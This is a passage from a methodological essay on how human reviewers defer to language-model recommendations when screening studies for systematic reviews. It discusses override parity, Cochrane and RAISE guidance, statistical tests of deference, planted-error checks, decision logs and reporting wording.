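The adjudicator can instead work alone from the abstract and the criteria, without knowing which decision came from the model or who the human reviewer was. The first reviewer may add a note but does not have to. The team needs to discuss disputes that arise because people understand a criterion differently, like the one about whether Volvo Trucks belongs to the software industry. It can do this in regular meetings on the criteria that cover both agreed and disputed records, so that nobody has to attend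 because of their own overrides.

Feedback should also be as likely after an agreement as after an override. If a senior colleague comments only on overrides, reviewers soon learn that they can avoid attention by agreeing with the model. If a reviewer disagrees with the model on 200 of 2,000 records, the colleague could give feedback on 200 records chosen at random from the full set, rather than on the 200 disagreements. About 20 of the chosen records would be disagreements. This takes roughly the same time, and reviewers can no longer avoid scrutiny by agreeing.

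Equalising effort is harder for extraction, because a checker who rejects a value normally has to replace it. Beck and colleagues recommend dividing the work so that one group checks each value and another corrects those the first group flags. A small review team could do this with two people who swap roles between papers. The team could also ask the checker to mark the supporting passage for every value, whether or not they accept it. That would reduce the difference in effort and encourage the checker to look at the paper each time.

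### Covidence's accept-or-reject feature

Covidence's *Beyond evaluation* describes an extraction feature in the company's commercial review platform that suggests who sponsored a study and shows supporting quotes beside the suggestion. The reviewer must actively accept or reject each suggestion. In the company's test on 107 studies, 92.2% of the suggestions were correct, and the feature missed none of the information it should have found.

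If the feature works as described, doing nothing does not count as accepting a suggestion, and the quotes make suggestions easier to check. Covidence does not say how many clicks each choice takes or whether a reviewer who rejects a suggestion must then type the right sponsor, so its description does not show that accepting and rejecting take equal effort. A team could find out by timing ten acceptances and ten rejections in a test project.

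Covidence sets the accuracy a feature must reach according to how much harm an error could do and how much human oversight there is. It required only 80% to 85% precision and recall for sponsorship suggestions, because an error would have a limited effect on a review's conclusions and a person decides on every suggestion. It withheld another feature, which would have excluded records automatically. Average recall was 98.6%, above the required 98%, but recall on the worst-performing review was 65.7%.

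Covidence sensibly treats a wrong exclusion as much more serious than a wrong sponsor. But it judges oversight partly by who makes the final decision, and a person can make every decision while copying most of the answers from the model. If people who must accept or reject suggestions defer as often as the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study did, they provide less protection than Covidence assumes when it sets the required accuracy.

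### When friction might help

Making overrides easy is not always a good idea. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received an AI's probability estimates, which they knew were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgements of their own. *Man and machine* (2026), on AI in the courts, describes a similar result from a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen. People who received an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but did significantly worse than the algorithm. In both cases, making people hesitate before an override might have improved the results.

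Berger and colleagues' data support the same conclusion, since people lost far more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, extra work did prevent needless corrections. If a team wants the most accurate decisions from a single reviewer who sees the model's advice, and all mistakes are equally serious, making overrides somewhat harder could be worthwhile.

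Friction removes the overrides that the reviewer is least confident about. That helps if those overrides are mostly mistakes and the mistakes have serious consequences. In screening, though, an override can be worth making even when it is probably wrong. In an earlier example, a record that the model excluded and the reviewer wanted to keep had a 23% chance of being relevant. If friction suppressed 100 overrides like that, the team would save about 13 hours by not reading 77 irrelevant papers, but would lose 23 relevant studies.

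A team that wants reviewers to hesitate before excluding a record can instead make every exclusion take more effort, whatever the model recommends. It could also ask for a reason only when a reviewer wants to exclude a record that the model would keep, as in the last row of the table of designs. The second design makes disagreeing harder than agreeing and so makes the reviewer less independent, but it favours keeping an irrelevant record over losing a relevant one, which is the more serious mistake. The team should then expect reviewers to agree with more of the model's inclusions, and should not treat that agreement as evidence that the model is accurate.

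If the model is better than the reviewer at a task, the team should consider letting it do that task alone, because a reviewer whom the software discourages from disagreeing adds time but provides little check on the model. Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommended assigning many cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone.

### What equal costs leave unsolved

Making agreement and disagreement take equal effort can slow everyone down if a team does it by adding work. Typing a 20-second reason for each of 200 overrides takes about an hour. Requiring a typed reason for all 2,000 decisions takes about 11 hours, more than the ten hours it would take to screen the records with the model's answers visible. Dropping the requirement saves the hour and also makes the effort equal. If the team needs reasons, recording each one with a two-second key press takes about an hour for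 all 2,000 records, the same as typing reasons only for overrides.

Making agreement and disagreement equally easy to record also does not remove anchoring, because the reviewer has to reach a decision before recording it. A reviewer who agrees with a visible "exclude" can press the key without reading the abstract, while one who disagrees has to read it, notice that the ages are missing and think about who attends community clinics. Rearranging the buttons cannot equalize that effort. Hiding the model's answer can, because the reviewer then has to judge every record without it.

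Agreeing and disagreeing should take equal effort even when reviewers decide before seeing the model's recommendation. In this commit-first workflow, a conflict with the model can't make the first decision harder to record, but it can make that decision harder to keep once the recommendation is revealed. If switching to the model's answer closes the record and keeping the original answer leads to a meeting, the reviewer has a reason to switch. A reviewer who has learned that the model excludes vague abstracts may even start excluding them at the first decision to avoid the meeting. Keeping the original answer should therefore take no more effort than changing it.

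Neither Beck and colleagues nor Schroeder and colleagues tested override parity in a systematic review. The Utrecht experiments, the LEADS study and the RobotReviewer trials involved screening or appraising studies, but none compared software that makes disagreeing take more effort than agreeing with software that makes the effort equal. The case for parity in reviews therefore rests on the threshold model and on experiments with online workers doing other tasks. A direct trial would give all reviewers the same model and records, randomly assign them to software that asks for a reason for every override or to software that never asks, and count how many of the model's wrong exclusions each group reversed. It would need many wrong exclusions to detect a difference, so the researchers would probably have to plant some, as Beck and colleagues did with their emissions figures.

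## What guidance requires, and how to test independence in a live review

In November 2025, four organisations that publish systematic reviews agreed on common rules for authors who use AI: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (a health research organisation) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The rules require human oversight but not blinding, so a team could follow them even if its reviewers read the model's answer before every decision. A team that wants to know whether its reviewers still judge independently has to measure this itself.

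### The joint statement

*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes review authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI and its effect on the findings. They must justify that decision by showing that the tool is sound, suits their review and will not make its conclusions less trustworthy. They can cite published evaluations or a similar review that used the tool for good reason. If they are still unsure, they may need to pilot it on their own records.

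Authors must report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", such as whether a study is eligible or how biased it might be. They give the tool's name, version and dates of use, its purpose, why they used it, its limitations and any financial or other interest they have in it. Where practical, they also publish the prompts and outputs. Because the rule covers suggestions, a team must disclose the tool even if a human made every final decision.

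Authors should describe how they used the AI and how they verified its output. They do not have to report whether the human saw the AI's suggestion before deciding, though a careful team could include this in the description. Flemyng and colleagues warn about opaque decisions, fabricated output and biased algorithms, but do not discuss automation bias.

This omission affects their suggestion to use AI as a second "reviewer" in rapid reviews, to catch some of the 13% of relevant studies that a single screener is estimated to miss. In the earlier calculation, adding the AI cut the loss to 1.3% if the human was blinded, but only to 3.9% with a deference rate of 30%.

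Cochrane's specialists in rapid reviews come closer to specifying whether the human or the model should decide first. In *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews*, Gartlehner, Nussbaumer‐Streit and colleagues (2025) propose that software re-examine the abstracts a single reviewer has excluded, so the human decides first. They also allow AI to offer an "independent suggestion", as long as a human verifies every output and makes the final decision. A human who reads that suggestion before deciding is not judging independently of the model, even though the model may well have reached it independently.

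### RAISE and the Cochrane Handbook

The joint statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), three papers by more than 30 authors. The first makes recommendations for everyone involved in reviews, the second covers building and evaluating tools, and the third covers choosing and using them. In April 2026, two of the authors presented the guidance to a US National Academies committee that is updating its standards for systematic reviews.

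In their presentation *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, Thomas and Hair distinguished verification, or checking that a tool's outputs are correct, from validation, or finding out whether the tool performs well enough for the review in question. They put screening, data extraction and quality assessment under validation. In *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, the software company Nested Knowledge interprets the April 2026 version of RAISE to mean that a team should either check every screening decision the tool makes or show within the review that the tool is adequate.

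Deference can undermine both options. A person who checks every decision while seeing the tool's answer is doing dependent verification, as the census clerks did. Validation can also go wrong if the people who supply the correct answers have seen the tool's. Suppose a team requires 95% sensitivity and tests a model whose true sensitivity is 93%. If the team's reviewers would miss 13% of relevant studies on their own and defer to the model 30% of the time, whether it includes or excludes a study, the model's measured sensitivity is 95.2%, and it passes.

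Flemyng (2026) points out in *Right tool, right job* that there is no agreed pass mark. CESAR, a Cochrane project testing AI tools in about 15 review updates, will stop using a screening tool if its estimated sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, work through an example in which a team uses AI to screen titles and abstracts for a review of climate and health. If the tool performs well enough, it could make the decisions, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. If not, it could make suggestions and leave the decisions to the authors. (Gartlehner and colleagues are stricter, and tell authors of rapid reviews not to automate any step fully.)

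Using a weak tool as an adviser is risky if reviewers defer to it. Suppose the tool misses 25% of relevant studies, and a reviewer who would miss 13% alone defers to it 30% of the time, whether it says to include or exclude a study. The reviewer's miss rate rises to 16.6%. When reviewers defer equally often in both directions, advice reduces their misses only if the tool misses fewer studies than they do. The team would do better to hide a weak tool's answers until reviewers have made their decisions, then use them to look for missed studies.

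Gartlehner and colleagues note that RAISE cautions against relying too much on AI without robust validation. Reviewers can also rely too much on a well-validated tool, and may be more likely to do so because it is usually right.

"Human oversight" has a broad meaning in this guidance. Flemyng writes that it is essentially about making a conscious, accountable decision to use AI, and that authors who take responsibility for the review, justify the tool and report its use have met the requirement. Cochrane's reporting template includes a place for steps taken to "review, verify, or override" the AI's outputs. But Lee and Song's reviewer checked all 77 of ChatGPT's proposed exclusions and could have overridden any of them, and six turned out to be eligible.

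The current Cochrane Handbook has similar rules. In *Reporting the review*, a chapter updated in July, Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues (2026) expect authors to describe how many people took part in each stage of selection, how they resolved disagreements and what automation they used. A separate disclosure covers the AI tool, its version, when and why the authors used it, and their justification. The chapter does not require authors to report whether the reviewers saw the tool's answers first.

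Cochrane's standard for conducting reviews, in *Selecting studies to include in the review*, does not mention AI. Read literally, it requires two people to work independently at full text, so a model cannot replace the second person there, though one human and a model would be enough for titles and abstracts. The standard does not specify whether two people still count as independent if both have read the same model's recommendation.

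### Randomly showing or hiding the model's answer

A team can measure deference during ordinary screening by hiding the model's answer on a random subset of records, as described earlier. The team runs the model on every record before screening starts and does not change the model after that. The software doesn't reveal the hidden answers until the test is over.

The team mainly cares about the records the model would exclude, because deferring to those answers loses studies. But the software must also hide some of the model's "include" answers. If it hid only exclusions, the reviewer would soon learn that a missing answer meant "exclude".

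Including a record that the model would exclude means disagreeing with it, so for these records d = 1 − (inclusion rate when shown ÷ inclusion rate when hidden).

Suppose there are 1,000 such records, split equally. The reviewer includes 40 of the 500 with hidden answers (8%) and 28 of the 500 with visible ones (5.6%). Then d is 1 − 5.6/8, or 0.30. On this estimate, seeing "exclude" prevented 30% of the inclusions the reviewer would otherwise have made.

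That estimate is very uncertain. The two rates differ by 2.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.6 points:

- √(0.08 × 0.92/500 + 0.056 × 0.944/500) = 0.016

The 95% confidence interval for the difference therefore runs from about −0.7 to 5.5 points, and the corresponding interval for d from roughly −0.12 to 0.56. The reviewer might not be deferring at all, or might be giving up more than half of their disagreements with the model.

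### How many records the test needs

Let p₁ be the true inclusion rate when the answer is hidden and p₂ the rate when it is visible. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

- n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Rates of 8% and 5.6% require about 1,725 records per group, or 3,450 in total. With half that number, the team would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. The table shows how the total changes with the deference rate and with how often the reviewer disagrees with the model's hidden exclusions.

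| Deference rate | Reviewer includes 8% when hidden | Reviewer includes 4% when hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,100 records | 2,300 records |
| 30% | 3,450 records | 7,150 records |
| 10% | 34,400 records | 71,700 records |

These totals count only records that the model would exclude. Measuring deference precisely takes more records than detecting it. Estimating a d of 0.30 to within about ten percentage points would take around 10,700 records at the 8% rate.

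Many reviews are too small for this, but a group that runs several reviews with the same model and software can combine the results. The software should randomise separately for each reviewer, so that differences between people do not distort the comparison. If reviewers differ greatly in how much they defer to the model, an average from three of them will not reliably predict how much a fourth defers. At the speeds assumed earlier, screening 1,725 records with the model's answers hidden would take nearly nine hours longer than with them visible.

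A team that runs a smaller test should publish the interval and should not treat a failure to find deference as proof of independence. In the example, the difference was not statistically significant, but it was still compatible with losing more than half of the reviewer's disagreements.

The test can also underestimate deference if seeing some of the model's answers changes how the reviewer judges records whose answers are hidden, a problem Wang and Baiocchi identified in experiments of this kind. Suppose a reviewer who had never seen the model's answers would have included 50 of the 500 hidden records. After learning that the model excludes vague abstracts, the reviewer includes only 40 of the hidden records and 28 of the visible ones. The test gives a d of 30%, but the loss is 44% compared with the 50 records the reviewer would have included originally.

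Detecting this requires a randomly chosen group of reviewers who never see the model's answers. A team of two cannot separate the effect of exposure from ordinary differences between its members. It can instead hide the model's answers for the first few hundred records, then compare decisions on those records with decisions on later records whose answers are also hidden, although changes in practice and tiredness could also affect the comparison. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that what one person sees does not affect another's decisions, so reviewers should not discuss individual recommendations until the test ends.

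Finally, d counts all lost inclusions equally, whether or not the studies were relevant. Reading the included papers in full gives some idea of which kind were lost. Suppose ten of the 40 papers included with the answer hidden prove eligible. If ten of the 28 included with the answer visible are also eligible, deference may have removed only irrelevant papers. If only seven are, it probably removed relevant and irrelevant papers at about the same rate. With so few eligible studies, though, chance could easily produce either result.

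### Why an override rate says little

Most teams already have a simpler number, the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers override. It combines three quantities. If w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, r the share of wrong ones that reviewers override and f the share of correct ones that they override, then:

- Override rate = w × r + (1 − w) × f

Three invented teams each check 1,000 proposed exclusions and override 50 of them:

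| | Wrong exclusions | Caught | Needless overrides | Relevant studies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 18 | 32 | 2 |
| Team B | 20 | 2 | 48 | 18 |
| Team C | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |

All three have an override rate of 5%, but Team B misses nine times as many relevant studies as Team A. Changes in the rate are just as ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2% during a review, the reviewers may be deferring more, or the software may have ranked the records so that the easy exclusions came last.

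Full-text reading shows which overrides were justified, but it does not reveal the wrong exclusions that reviewers accepted. Team C would learn that all 50 of its overrides were correct and might conclude that its checking was excellent, even though it had missed ten studies.

A second person can look for such misses by rescreening a random sample of the accepted exclusions without knowing the earlier decisions, with other records mixed in to disguise where the sample came from. A sample of 200 from Team B's 950 accepted exclusions would contain about four of its 18 missed studies on average. A sample of the same size from Team A's would probably contain neither of its two.

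### Planting known errors

A team can also test its reviewers by planting wrong recommendations, as Beck and colleagues did with their emissions figures. It adds records of studies it knows to be eligible, perhaps from an earlier version of the review, to the queue. The reviewer sees "exclude" on half of them and no recommendation on the other half, and the team compares how many the reviewer keeps in each half. The team also needs to hide the recommendation on some ordinary records, or the planted ones will stand out.

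Planting eligible studies marked "exclude" takes far fewer records than randomly hiding real recommendations. A reviewer working alone might keep 87% of eligible studies, compared with 8% of everything the model would exclude, so there are many more disagreements per record that the model's recommendation could suppress. If d is 30%, the reviewer keeps about 61% of the planted studies, and about 80 of them give the team an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 87%.

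But planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Earlier reviewers found these studies, often because the abstracts were clear. A model's real mistakes may involve abstracts as vague as the tai chi trial's. Reviewers may also recognise well-known studies. A team could plant records with vague abstracts, but it may not have enough of them.

Planting errors also makes the model look less reliable. In a review with 40 relevant studies, a model with 90% sensitivity wrongly excludes four. Planting 80 eligible records and marking half of them "exclude" raises the wrong exclusions to 44. A reviewer who notices may become more suspicious than usual, and the measured deference rate will then be too low. Spreading the planted records over several reviews reduces this problem.

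The team should tell reviewers that the queue contains planted errors, without identifying them, because colleagues who discover a secret test may not trust the next one. The warning may itself make reviewers more careful. Someone who is not screening should keep a list of the records with planted errors, remove them from the review's counts and restore any study the review needs.

### Time stamps and logs of changes

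To show that a reviewer decided before seeing the model's answer, the software needs to record both when the reviewer decided and when it first displayed the answer to that reviewer. The time the model ran is not enough, because the software may have kept the answer hidden for weeks. A decision made after the answer was displayed cannot count as independent of the model.

Time stamps show only what happened inside the software. A reviewer may have opened a spreadsheet of the model's answers, heard about one from a colleague or guessed it from the record's place in the queue. If the team imports decisions from another program, they may all carry the time of the import. Very quick decisions can be a sign that someone is approving answers without reading, but a reviewer can exclude an obviously irrelevant study in two seconds. A two-minute decision may include time away from the screen.

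In a commit-first workflow, the software can also log what reviewers do after they see the model's answer. Suppose a reviewer initially includes 80 records that the model would exclude, then changes 24 of them to "exclude" after seeing its answers. The reviewer has switched to the model's answer in 30% of those disagreements. The log should also cover changes from "exclude" to "include", so the team knows how many studies the model helped recover.

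Some products record less than this. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) describes software that logs whether users accepted or overrode AI suggestions. An "accepted" entry could mean that the reviewer had already reached the same conclusion or adopted the suggestion after seeing it. A team using such a log needs a separate record of the reviewer's first decision.

Even a complete log does not capture influence on the first decision, such as a habit of excluding vague abstracts that the reviewer learned from earlier answers. The number of changes is also hard to interpret. A reviewer who rarely switches may be too attached to their first answers, as the veterinary radiologists probably were, while one who often switches may be responding to good arguments. Reviewers may also avoid changing their minds if they know that a manager will read the log. Reading the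 full text of the papers that reviewers switched to "exclude" would at least show how many relevant studies those changes would have lost.

### What a review could publish

Readers need to know what the team hid, from whom and until when, and how it handled disagreements and changes. If the team started showing answers partway through, it should give the date and the number of records affected. Cumpston and colleagues already expect authors to explain departures from their protocol. A review in which one human and a model screened the abstracts could publish this:

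> One reviewer and a language model (name, version and dates of use) each screened all 2,000 titles and abstracts. The software presented the records in random order and hid the model's decisions, scores, explanations and highlights until the reviewer had locked all 2,000 decisions. A colleague who took no part in screening set up the model, and nobody changed it after screening began. We calculated agreement from the locked decisions, which the reviewer could not change after seeing the model's answers. We read the full text of every record that either the reviewer or the model included. At full text, two people judged each paper without seeing the model's output or each other's decisions, and a third person settled disagreements. We have published the decision log, including the time of each decision and the time the software revealed the model's answers.

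The disclosure that Cochrane requires would also cover the justification for using the model, its limitations and any interests the authors have in it. If the reviewer saw the model's answers while screening, the team can replace the account of blinding with a simpler one:

> One reviewer checked the model's recommendation for each record and could change it. We do not count the reviewer and the model as independent assessors.
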